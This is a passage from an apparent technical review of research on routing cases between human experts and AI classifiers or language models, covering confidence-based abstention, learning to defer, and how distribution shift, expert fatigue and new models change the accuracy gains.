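The hospital's rule beats either the human or the classifier alone because the human is better on rare scans. Studies with real people can show whether such advantages exist outside made-up examples, and whether a system can find them well enough to beat the better of the two working alone. In most of these studies, the AI was more accurate overall than the people, so it is usually the baseline to beat.

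### Splitting work by the AI's confidence

One simple rule is abstention, where an AI passes a case to people when its confidence is low. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule at Google DeepMind on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by the language model Gemini were accurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that answer. Five or six people from a group of 475 online participants also judged each sentence without help, and their majority answer was the human verdict.

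The AI kept every sentence on which its confidence was above 0.62, and people decided the other 280:

| | AI confident (1,638 sentences) | AI unsure (280) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | about 92% | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Human majority | about 82% | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| Split by confidence | about 92% | 71.3% | 89.3% |

These real data show the same pattern as the scan example. Both the AI and the people found the second group harder, but the AI's accuracy fell much further. The people's lead of 10.8 points on 14.6% of the sentences gives a statistically significant gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone (p = 0.012). Confidence isn't quite a context in the sense used here, because the AI has to answer before anyone can assign the sentence, but running the AI requires few resources compared with a person's time.

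Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it did best on these same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, although a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI. The human verdicts were also expensive, and an operator who could pay for only one person per sentence would have gained less, because individual participants were right only 75.1% of the time.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided the first of these problems by choosing the rule with one group of people and testing it on another. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The AI was GPT-4o without web access, and the researchers adjusted its stated probabilities so that they matched how often the statements were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and could see the AI's probability. The results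 showed where people were more accurate than the AI, which was roughly where the AI gave a statement between a 33% and a 69% chance of being true. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. In the second stage, 2,000 new people worked under several arrangements:

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% |
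| AI | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who don't see its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who do see it | 74.9% |

Both ways of dividing the work did better than the AI alone, the better one by 1.6 points (p < 0.001). This is stronger evidence than a result from a rule tuned and scored on the same answers.

However, the gain may not last as AI models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict the gain with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had web access and was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. On the same sample, the share of statements that people should judge fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol, and the gain over the AI alone fell from 2.3 points to 0.4. This implies that people's average lead over the AI on the statements they received fell from about five points to three. These predictions assume that people would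 respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The true gain might be even smaller, because when the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

In medicine, the best-known system of this type is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It uses past cases to learn for which AI scores clinicians are more reliable than the AI. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure of two readers and an arbitrator, with the same rate of missed cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. The baseline was the human procedure, which may not be better than the AI alone. A second test, on tuberculosis screening, compared CoDoC with both clinicians alone and the AI alone. For three of five commercial AI products,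 false alarms fell by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases. Both tests used past records, so no clinician knew that a machine had chosen the cases.

### A broader test without an average gain

Jain and several new collaborators later tried the same idea on a much wider range of tasks in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026). They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers from a language model, judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and answering questions about different cultures. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

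The people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Sonnet was right and the people wrong on 15.5% of the questions, and the reverse happened on 12.7%, so the oracle gap was 12.7 points. The gap is this large partly because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which both sides made plenty of mistakes, and dropped any on which their screening AI was right at least 70% of the time. It would probably be smaller in work that AI already does well.

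They then tried to capture the gap with 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting the confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each, they kept the routing rule that did best on the test questions. Even with that advantage, the rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of people or the model alone. The baseline also benefited somewhat from hindsight, since it was whichever source turned out to be better, but that can't explain the absence of a gain anywhere near 12.7 points.

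The difference from the DeepMind result is most likely due to the quality of the confidence scores. Given one question that Sonnet got right and one that it got wrong, its stated confidence was higher on the right one 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for people, whose confidence was measured by how far the three raters agreed. With scores this weak, a rule that sends low-confidence questions to people will send many that the model would have got right.

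Task type might have been a better guide than confidence. People had a relatively large share of useful corrections on the deception tasks, while on questions about bias and fairness the model was much more often the one that was right. Shi and colleagues fitted their confidence rules to all the training tasks together, and a confidence score is a weak indication of which kind of task a question belongs to. An operator with enough marked examples of each task could use a table by task type, like Lee's table for language models. But task type won't always be enough. Shi and colleagues also tried a router that used each question's content, and it still missed many of people's useful corrections on the deception tasks.

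### Where people's advantage comes from

A person can beat a classifier on some inputs by using information the classifier lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patients, with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-rays. The reference was the average judgment of five experienced chest specialists. The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. But access to the history brought the radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the reference, so the history contained useful information that the AI lacked.

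Agarwal and colleagues also used the experiment's results to calculate the best way to divide the cases, treating a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the division that minimized harm from mistakes involved radiologists in 51% of cases, mostly those in which the AI was unsure. This division led to less harm than giving every case to the AI or every case to the radiologists, and it saved $4.90 of the $10 cost of a reading. When a missed diagnosis was assumed to cost less than about $100, the best division gave almost every case to the AI, because the radiologists' time was worth more than the mistakes they prevented. The researchers didn't test these divisions in a trial.

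When people outperform a classifier because they have information it lacks, they lose that advantage once the classifier gets the same information. Clinical histories are hard to obtain for training, for practical and privacy reasons, but a hospital that could train its classifier on them would have less reason to send these cases to a radiologist.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), by Alur and colleagues, presents a statistical test that a hospital can use to check whether its experts know something that its data doesn't contain. Two patients may have the same or nearly the same recorded features, yet the doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor knew nothing beyond those features, swapping the two decisions would match the patients' outcomes just as well on average. The test randomly swaps decisions across many such pairs and checks whether the real decisions fit the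 outcomes better than the swapped ones. Alur and colleagues applied it to emergency doctors treating acute gastrointestinal bleeding and found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score.

Passing this test doesn't mean that assigning any cases to the doctors would help. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of patients in every context and a doctor on 80%, but the doctor sometimes notices signs that aren't recorded in the classifier's input. The doctor would pass the test, but the classifier is dominant, so the best assignment rule gives it every patient. The doctor's knowledge would help only if it were combined with the classifier's answer, or if someone could tell beforehand which patients have the unrecorded signs. Alur and colleagues accordingly present their result as a case for experts working with an algorithm, even one more accurate than the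 experts.

Rare cases may be another source of advantage, and the scan example depends on this. The usual argument is that people can learn a rare disease from a textbook and a few patients, while a classifier needs many labelled examples. *Comparative Advantage of Humans versus AI in the Long Tail* (Agarwal, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 79 chest conditions, with the same radiologists and two AI systems. CheXpert was trained on X-rays labelled for 12 conditions and can detect only those. CheXzero was trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, so it can look for any condition that someone can describe in words.

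Each reader, whether an AI or a radiologist, was scored on the share of patient pairs it ranked in the same order as a panel of specialists. Guessing would score 0.5. CheXpert scored 0.72 on its 12 conditions but did much worse on the rarest of them, which fits the usual argument. Those 12 also made up less than 60% of all positive findings, so a hospital that relied on CheXpert would have needed people for the rest. CheXzero averaged 0.67 over all 79 conditions, against 0.58 for the radiologists, and also beat them on the rarest of the 12. With this newer kind of AI, therefore, a condition's rarity alone was no longer a reason to assign it to a radiologist.

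Despite these averages, the radiologists may still have been better on a fair number of conditions, because CheXzero's scores varied far more across conditions (a standard deviation of 0.15) than theirs did (0.06). Some of that variation is surely noise from having few patients with each condition. Even with a good ranking of patients, somebody still has to choose the score above which a patient counts as ill, which is difficult for a very rare disease. A hospital therefore has to measure whether humans or classifiers are better at reading its rare scans, rather than assume that humans are.

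People can also be useful because they make different mistakes from models. In Shi and colleagues' tests, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the held-out questions, an oracle choosing between people and one of the models would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 74.9% for an oracle choosing between the two models. These results agree with the earlier findings on error consistency in vision. People are therefore a more promising partner for a model than another model is, but the routers' failure shows that little of the potential gain comes automatically.

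### Why studies of AI advice don't measure assignment

In most research on people and AI, the AI gives advice and a person makes every decision, rather than the two dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on combinations of people and AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, and results were worse for decision tasks than for creative ones. Only three of the experiments divided tasks by each side's strengths, according to Big Medium's summary of the analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, though readers often take the overall result as evidence that people and AI don't complement each other.

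Advice from an AI works only if the person can tell when to follow it. Assigning each input to either the person or the AI removes the need to weigh one opinion against another, but it works only if the router can identify who is better on each input. A poor result for advice may therefore reflect how people weigh opinions more than whether their strengths differ from the AI's.

The second fact-checking experiment compared showing people the AI's advice with dividing the statements between people and the AI, using the same task and the same AI. People who saw the AI's probability for every statement were right 72.3% of the time, a percentage point below the AI alone. Anyone who had tested only this arrangement would have concluded that people added nothing. Dividing the statements, without showing people the AI's assessment of any individual statement, raised accuracy to 74.7%. Also showing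 the AI's probability to the people who judged the uncertain statements added 0.2 points, well within the margin of error.

On average, seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' assessments, although it moved them about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and did harm when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and also treating them as independent evidence, even though the predictions and the radiologists' own opinions came largely from the same X-rays. For example, when a radiologist sees a faint shadow and the AI then flags a possible problem, the AI has often just detected the same shadow.

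Advice can also remove the differences between people and classifiers that make assignment worthwhile. In one of Shi and colleagues' arrangements, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short justification. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the suggestions. That reduces the oracle gap from 12.7 points to about seven. Even when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and the correct answer was on the list, people who picked from the list rarely chose the correct one (11% of the time on one deception dataset), although nothing showed them which answer Sonnet ranked first. Different questions and raters could account for some of these differences, and Shi and colleagues treat them as comparisons between conditions, not as proof of cause and effect.

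The content of the AI's advice affects how much it helps. When Jain and colleagues gave people only search results and quoted evidence for the sentences the AI was unsure about, the whole system's accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Showing the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence led people to trust it too much. As people became more practised, however, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of advice became harmful. An operator who combines assignment with advice would therefore need to keep checking whether the advice helps.

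### Who decides who answers

In the fact-checking studies, a machine decided which cases went to people, but people can also decide which cases to keep. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes three experiments in which people and an AI classified images, and the AI did better. When people could pass images to the AI, they did better than on their own but worse than the AI alone.

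In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and Ketter, 2019), people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which images to hand over, but not when the people chose. The AI gained even from partners who were poor at the task. Dislike of algorithms didn't explain the people's bad choices, since they seemed to value the AI's help and tried hard to follow a delegation strategy the researchers had given them. The version published later, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues), attributes the failure to people's poor knowledge of their own ability. People can't keep the images they are likely to get right if they don't know which those are.

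The fact-checking participants had the same weakness. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they marked as certainly true, 16% were false. A person who kept every statement they felt certain about would have kept many that should have gone to the AI.

Knowing one's own strengths isn't enough to divide the work well either. Suppose the hospital's human reader knows that common scans are easier, keeps those and passes the rare ones to the classifier. Accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.775, which is worse than either reader alone. The human is right about which scans are hard but doesn't know that they are even harder for the classifier. If the classifier instead keeps the scans on which it is confident and passes the rest to the human, accuracy is 0.905, the best possible. That is partly luck, because the classifier's accuracy varies more than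 the human's.

A confidence score that tracks the AI's own accuracy divides the work well when the human's accuracy is fairly steady, because the cases where the AI is least accurate are then also the ones where the human does better than the AI. The machine's success in these experiments therefore doesn't mean that machines understand the people they work with. When people's accuracy varies a lot from case to case, assigning cases well also requires information about the people.

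### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

The two doctors on two wards showed that following the more confident agent can be worse than using either one. Peng and colleagues derive their general theorem from these premises:

1. The task has two possible answers, and all mistakes count the same.
2. Every agent gives a calibrated probability for each case.
3. A fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. It sees nothing else about the case and makes no random choices.
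4. The rule must do at least as well as the least accurate agent in every situation that fits the other premises.

As before, the conclusion is that the rule must follow a single agent unless another is completely certain. The fourth premise requires the rule to beat only the worst agent, but it must do so in every possible situation, including very unlucky ones.

The proof builds such a situation. If a rule doesn't always follow agent 1, it overrules agent 1 at some set of stated probabilities. One can then invent a group of cases that produce exactly those probabilities and on which agent 1 is usually right, and add other cases that keep every agent calibrated. On this group, the rule does worse than agent 1 and no better than any other agent. Repeating this for each agent and combining the groups gives a situation in which the rule does worse than every agent. The two-ward example works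 the same way, with one ward for each doctor.

Calibration doesn't prevent this because it describes each agent separately. A calibrated doctor who gives patients a 95% chance of illness is right about 95% of them overall, but perhaps only half of those on whom a colleague disagrees. The exception is complete certainty, since a calibrated agent who gives a probability of 100% is never wrong, even when another agent disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest using this exception by having one agent make the decisions and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. This would be risky with real people, because the fact-checkers who said they were certain were wrong in 16% to 29% of cases.

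Two kinds of knowledge get around the theorem. One is knowing that the agents make their errors independently, which rules out the worst situations and is why majority votes can come with guarantees. We can't assume this of a person and an AI that learned from people's work. The other is data on predictions and outcomes, which learning to defer uses. Contextual assignment doesn't meet the theorem's third premise because it also uses the input. The DeepMind rule uses only the AI's confidence and the two verdicts, but Jain and colleagues had found by measurement that people did better than the AI below the confidence cut-off. They didn't claim that the rule would work for every task.

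One method that Shi and colleagues tried adjusts the person's and the model's confidence separately, so that each is roughly calibrated, and then follows whichever is higher. This is very close to what the theorem rules out. Another of their methods learned from both confidence scores together but didn't consistently do better. A guarantee requires data on how the agents behave together, but that data doesn't help much when the scores contain little information about who will be right.

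### Objections from the workplace

Some people object that a person should answer for every important decision. Medical regulation in the United States largely follows this principle, since most of the AI tools approved for clinical decisions support a clinician and don't act alone. Requiring a person to make every decision can lower accuracy, however. In the second fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement in which people made every decision was right about 72.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the best one that let the AI decide some cases alone. A hospital might reasonably accept a loss of two or three percentage points to keep a doctor responsible for every patient, but it should do so knowingly. A doctor's signature also guarantees less than it seems to if the doctor mostly repeats the AI's answer. Assigning each case to either a doctor or the AI at least makes clear which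 one decided it, although the hospital or the manufacturer then has to accept liability for the cases that no doctor saw.

Deskilling is harder to answer. A radiologist who never reads common scans may slowly get worse at them, and trainees may never learn what a normal scan looks like. The hospital would notice only when the classifier failed and somebody had to take over. One remedy, which Alves and colleagues suggested for fraud analysts, is to give people some randomly chosen cases. If the human read one in ten of the common scans, the hospital would lose 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.007, or 0.7 points of its six-point gain. It would also keep learning how accurate the human is on those scans. Whether one in ten is enough to maintain a skill is unknown. Skills may fade over years, but participants in the fact-checking experiments worked for an hour or two at a time, and even the longest part of the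 radiology experiment took only months.

People who receive only the hard cases may do worse on them than they did in the trial used to set up the system. Pesenti and colleagues found a similar effect when people received a lopsided mix of galaxy images. The second fact-checking experiment is more reassuring. In its first stage, everybody saw statements of all kinds, and Agarwal and colleagues used the results to predict how well people would do on the uncertain ones. In the second stage, people working under the divided arrangements received only uncertain statements. The prediction for the division without advice was 74.8%, and the result was 74.7%. But each person judged only eight statements under each arrangement, too few for anyone to become tired or discouraged.

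People also put in less effort when they think the AI has the answer. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when they saw that the AI was certain it was true than when they saw that the AI was completely unsure. This is an argument for assigning such statements to the AI alone and leaving people the ones on which they try harder.

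## How distribution shift changes the gain

A router learns from past cases which agent is better on which inputs, but later cases may differ from those. Statisticians call this *distribution shift*. The hospital might start to receive more rare scans, while both readers remain as good at each kind as before. A new scanner might produce images that the classifier reads badly. Or the human might read well at nine in the morning and worse by noon. An operator needs to know which of these has happened, because a change in the mix of scans may need no response, while a change in accuracy can make a good routing rule worse than using a single reader.

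### A different mix of inputs

Without workload limits, the best rule gives each input to the agent with the highest μ(x), and it doesn't matter how often x occurs. If only the mix changes, the old rule is still the best one, but its gain changes. When a share r of the scans is rare, the rule gains 0.20r over the classifier and 0.10(1 − r) over the human. The gain over the best fixed agent is the smaller of the two:

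| Rare scans | Classifier | Human | Best rule | Gain over best fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.933 | 0.848 | 0.943 | 0.010 |
| 30% | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.905 | 0.060 |
| One third | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.067 |
| 70% | 0.705 | 0.815 | 0.845 | 0.030 |

The gain peaks when one third of scans are rare, because the two readers are then equally accurate overall. At 5%, the router adds one correct reading per 100 scans, and the hospital might reasonably do without it. At 70%, the human is the better single reader, and the router improves on the human's accuracy by 0.03. But a manager who measured the readers when 30% of scans were rare, and still gave every scan to the classifier after the share rose to 70%, would get accuracy 0.14 below the router's.

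The rule's accuracy is six points lower in the last row than at 30%, although no other rule could do better. A fall in overall accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a router is out of date.

All this assumes that the router has the correct x. Suppose again that a program guesses whether each scan is rare or common and is wrong 20% of the time. When 30% of scans are rare, following its guesses gains 0.034 over using the classifier alone. When 5% are rare, it loses 0.011, because most of the scans it labels rare are actually common, and the classifier reads those better.

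When the classifier and the human must each read a fixed share of the scans, the best assignment rule depends on the proportion of rare scans. Suppose the classifier must read 70% of the scans and the human 30%. When 30% are rare, each can read the scans it is better at, with the human taking all the rare ones and the classifier all the common ones. When 70% are rare, that rule would give the human more than twice the permitted share. The best rule then gives the classifier all the common scans and four-sevenths of the rare ones, for an accuracy of 0.765. When 5% are rare, the human must also read some common scans to reach 30%.

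The shadow prices change with the share of rare scans. When 5% of scans are rare, the classifier's price must be 0.10 above the human's, and when 70% are rare, it must be 0.20 below. The running counters that Wu and colleagues use would adjust the prices without a new estimate of that share.

### A change in accuracy

Suppose the new scanner lowers the classifier's accuracy on common scans from 0.95 to 0.75. Under the old rule, the classifier still reads those scans, and overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.765. The human alone would score 0.835. Contextual assignment is worse than giving every scan to the human, because the human is now better on both kinds of scan.

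A short calculation gives the general condition. Let R₁ and R₂ be the inputs that the old rule sends to agents 1 and 2, and let P′ and Δ′ be the new mix and the new accuracy gap. Then

old rule − agent 2 = P′(R₁) × average Δ′ on R₁

old rule − agent 1 = −P′(R₂) × average Δ′ on R₂.

A stale rule does worse than giving every input to one agent when that agent is now better, on average, on the inputs the rule sends to the other agent. In the hospital example, the first line is 0.7 × (−0.10) = −0.07, so the stale rule does worse than the human alone. The second is 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06, so the rule still beats the classifier alone.

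A rule can be wrong about many inputs and still beat both agents, because only average accuracy matters. The hospital's rule becomes less accurate than the human alone only when the classifier's accuracy on common scans falls below 0.85. If the classifier got much worse at rare scans instead, the rule's accuracy wouldn't change, because the human already reads those.

The answer changes again if the human can read only 30% of the scans, because the hospital can't give the human all of them. The classifier is now less accurate than the human by 0.10 on common scans and 0.20 on rare ones, so the human should still read the rare scans. This old rule is the best available, with an accuracy of 0.765 against 0.744 for a random split. When workload shares are fixed, a change in the mix of scans changes the rule, but a general decline in one agent's accuracy may not.

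Whether a change counts as one of mix or of accuracy depends on the router's input features. In an earlier example, the classifier scored 0.59 on blurred common scans and 0.99 on clear ones, and the human scored 0.85 on both. If the new scanner blurs 60% of the common scans, the classifier's accuracy on common scans falls to 0.75. A router that uses only the kind of scan would still send common scans to the classifier, even though the human is now more accurate on them. A router that also detects blur would score 0.874 without any retraining, because it already sends blurred scans to the human.

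### Experts who tire

Drift changes the best assignment for a type of case only if it changes whether the human or the classifier is more accurate on it. In a mammography workshop, 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of cancer-free cases in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues cite these figures as a reason for routers to account for time of day. If the hospital's human lost the same 11 points on rare scans, the human would still be nine points ahead of the classifier on them. The assignments would stay the same, but the gain would shrink from six points to 2.7.

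If the drift follows a regular pattern, the time of day is another feature of the context. Standard learning to defer compares the classifier with the expert's average accuracy over the whole session, while Mou and colleagues compare it with the expert's accuracy at the time of each case. One version of their method learns a separate deferral score for each position in a sequence of cases. The other feeds each case, together with the expert's result from the most recent deferral, into a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier inputs.

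They tested both on CIFAR-10 photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy over 50 images followed the records of three real annotators. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Annotator | Standard method | Score for each position | History-based | History-based, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| 1004 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| 54 | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

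Both versions also beat the classifier alone and the expert alone. The last column shows that the expert's recent results contributed little. The simulated experts tired on the same schedule in the test as in training, so knowing the position in the sequence was nearly enough. Recent results mattered more when the expert departed from the schedule. They added 0.58 points during a temporary, unexpected 15-point drop in annotator 454's accuracy.

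Unlike real people, the simulated experts were equally likely to be right on every image at a given moment, so Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' actual answers. The history-based version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over the standard method. These gains were close to the simulated ones, but the smallest could be due to chance because there were only 200 answers per annotator.

A second test used chest X-rays and a radiologist simulated over a working week. The system's score for ranking patients with a finding above those without it, where guessing scores 0.5, rose from 0.792 to 0.836. Mou and colleagues had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the result does not reliably predict the gain on a real ward. On tweets, with three invented patterns of fatigue and practice, the history-based version gained between 0.9 and 1.4 points.

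### Experts who come and go

These systems learn from full records of one expert. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts without records and whose pool of experts can change, as when clinicians work in shifts. For each task, the system receives the input and a list of available experts. It answers the task itself or picks one of those experts, and then learns only whether the chosen answer was right. It occasionally picks at random to explore.

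Under some technical conditions, the system's total extra loss over T tasks provably grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on the average extra loss per task is therefore proportional to 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many tasks.

The guarantee compares the system with the best single rule in hindsight, which limits its value under drift. If two experts swap specialities halfway through and nothing in the input reveals the swap, any single rule will be wrong about them half the time, so a system could match the best rule and still do badly.

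The experiments tested harder conditions than the guarantee assumes. In one, the system sorted 100,000 news articles into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the other two. The experts changed specialities during the run and were sometimes unavailable. The experts the system chose were mostly right, and its overall accuracy rose.

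The system made about 6% of its choices at random over the whole run, but only about 3% by the end. At that later rate, it tries each of the seven options (four categories and three experts) at random about once every 220 tasks. That may be too infrequent for it to detect a late change, so an operator who expects changes to continue should keep the rate of random choices from falling further.

### Shift as a source of specialists

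Wu and colleagues suggest that learning while assigning is useful under distribution shift. Their experiments include shift, but it is between the agents' training data and the tasks they later receive. The router benefited from differences that this shift created or exposed, as when Camelyon17 classifiers from two hospitals were used in a third, or when two language models judged comments about different demographic groups.

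The task distribution doesn't change once tasks begin to arrive. The theory assumes that every context is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the experiments present the tasks in random order, which removes any trend. The main experiments vary the workload shares and the batch size but not the amount of shift, so we can't tell from them whether the gain grows or shrinks as the third hospital becomes less like the other two.

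Distribution shift could raise or lower the gain. A moderate shift might make each classifier fail on different images, which would raise E|Δ| and with it the gain. A severe shift might reduce both classifiers to guessing on every image, which would leave no difference in accuracy and therefore no gain. One could test this by measuring the same two classifiers' accuracy gap at a series of hospitals increasingly unlike the ones they were trained on.

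### Whether accuracy rankings survive

If distribution shift lowers every agent's accuracy but leaves their ranking unchanged, a manager can keep using the best fixed agent without measuring accuracy again. Studies of classifiers have often found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data also tend to have higher accuracy on new data, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*.

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on new data overall, yet less accurate on much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets, then searched the new data for subsets on which the generally better models did worse. On chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation between the models'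 accuracy on familiar and new images was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 new images, it was −0.60. Subsets with a reversed ranking also made up between a quarter and two-fifths of the new Camelyon17 images, depending on the hospital, and about half of the toxic-comment data.

A deliberate search for reversals is likely to find some, but Salaudeen and colleagues checked each subset on models not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. In this report's terms, a reversal is an advantage region for the weaker model, so a router could gain from it. The router would first have to recognise the region from visible features, whereas the search relied on the models' results. Some subsets did have recognisable features, such as infrared images and partly hidden animals in wildlife photographs.

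*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the usual pattern, in which models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data, is an artefact of popular benchmarks that leave out harmful kinds of shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports one way to produce the opposite pattern. In its example, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted the answer less well in new data than in training, and some training labels were wrong. Among models that fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, those that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate on new data. Stopping the training early restored the usual pattern.

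Model rankings also depend on which inputs have changed. *Beyond Random Splits* (2026) ranks models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Two tests with unfamiliar drugs gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.895. When the proteins were unfamiliar too, the ranking was closer to the reverse, with rank correlations of −0.73 and −0.77 with the first two tests. A manager who picked the best model for unfamiliar drugs would probably have picked one of the worst for cases where both the drug and the protein were unfamiliar.

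### Routers on unfamiliar questions

Tests of language-model routers usually draw the training and test questions from the same datasets. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, instead left out one dataset at a time, trained routers on the others, and tested them on the one they had left out. These are some of the results on RouterBench, a collection of seven datasets with 11 models. The net score is accuracy minus a penalty for each dollar spent, averaged over 13 sizes of penalty:

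| | Accuracy, familiar datasets | Accuracy, new dataset | Net score, familiar datasets | Net score, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.2% | 79.2% | 0.699 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbours by meaning | 79.3% | 79.0% | 0.728 | 0.662 |
| Nearest neighbours by hidden state | 79.5% | 78.5% | 0.735 | 0.701 |
| Weighted datasets, by hidden state | 79.3% | 79.2% | 0.722 | 0.716 |
| Oracle | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.903 | 0.903 |

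On accuracy alone, none of the tested routers beat the best single model on new datasets, on either benchmark. Several matched its accuracy to four decimal places, probably because they chose that model every time. The routers had little gain to lose, since even on familiar datasets the best one gained only 0.4 points on RouterBench, where an oracle router would have gained nearly 13.

Nearest-neighbour lookup by meaning does well on familiar datasets, but its advantage in net score disappeared on new ones. Normally, about 95% of a question's 100 nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. Without that dataset, one other dataset supplied 78% of the neighbours on average. It was rarely the most useful one for predicting which model to choose, since questions on similar topics can suit different models.

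Torti and colleagues got better results by running each question partway through a language model and using the model's internal numerical state, or hidden state, to find similar questions. The neighbours then almost always had the same answer format as the new question, such as multiple choice. Restricting the meaning-based lookup to questions with the same format raised its net score on RouterBench from 0.662 to 0.697, most of the way to the hidden-state lookup's 0.701, but helped much less on the second benchmark. On RouterBench, most of the improvement came from better cost predictions. This fits the accuracy results, because a router may still predict which model is cheap for a new kind of question when it can no longer predict which is best.

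In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two routers trained on full results averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on three unfamiliar tasks, while the largest model alone scored 64.5%. A third router, trained on one model's result at a time, reached 66.1%. Its gain over the largest model came from a single task, and the largest model did best on the other two.

Smaller shifts do less damage. *LLM Router* (2026) describes routers trained on science and engineering questions and tested on humanities and social science questions from the same exam. They scored between 0.4 and 5.7 points lower than routers trained on a full mix, though some of the loss may come from having less training data. The router that was best after full training, at 91.3%, lost the most and dropped to fourth of six. *SeLMRoute* (2026) likewise finds that routing is harder for questions from an entirely new domain,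 such as mathematics or code, than for questions from a new dataset when the training data includes related datasets. An operator who picks a router for its score on familiar questions may therefore pick one that performs badly on others.

### New models in the pool

Users' questions may stay the same while the models change. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) handles this by giving the router the list of available models along with each question, much as Dang and colleagues do with experts. The router still needs information about a model it has never used, which designers supply as either a written description or a sample of the model's results.

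Routers can adapt to new models from descriptions alone, to some extent. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced a router's three most-used models with three others and gave the router only descriptions of the replacements. The router chose the new models for 98% of questions and scored 54.0%, compared with 60.6% after retraining. The descriptions were enough to steer it to the new models, but it was much worse at choosing the right one for each question. *Router-R1* (2025) reports slightly better results after adding two models by description alone, but that is an easier test because the old models were still available.

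Measured results are a firmer basis for routing. If a table lists each model's accuracy by question type, adding a model only requires filling in one more column. In *Federate the Router* (2026), running three new models on 10% of the stored questions was enough to improve the trade-off between accuracy and cost. *ICL-Router* (2025) runs each new model on a fixed set of questions and gives the router a summary of the results.

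Very small samples of a new model's results can help if the router has already learned how other models' strengths tend to correlate. The router in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026) needed only 16 results from a new model to perform better with that model than without it. For a model that is right 80% of the time, 16 results alone would give a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is far too large to compare models by type of question. Predictions for individual questions remain rough. *IRT-Router* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.67 in predicting whether a new model's answers would be correct.

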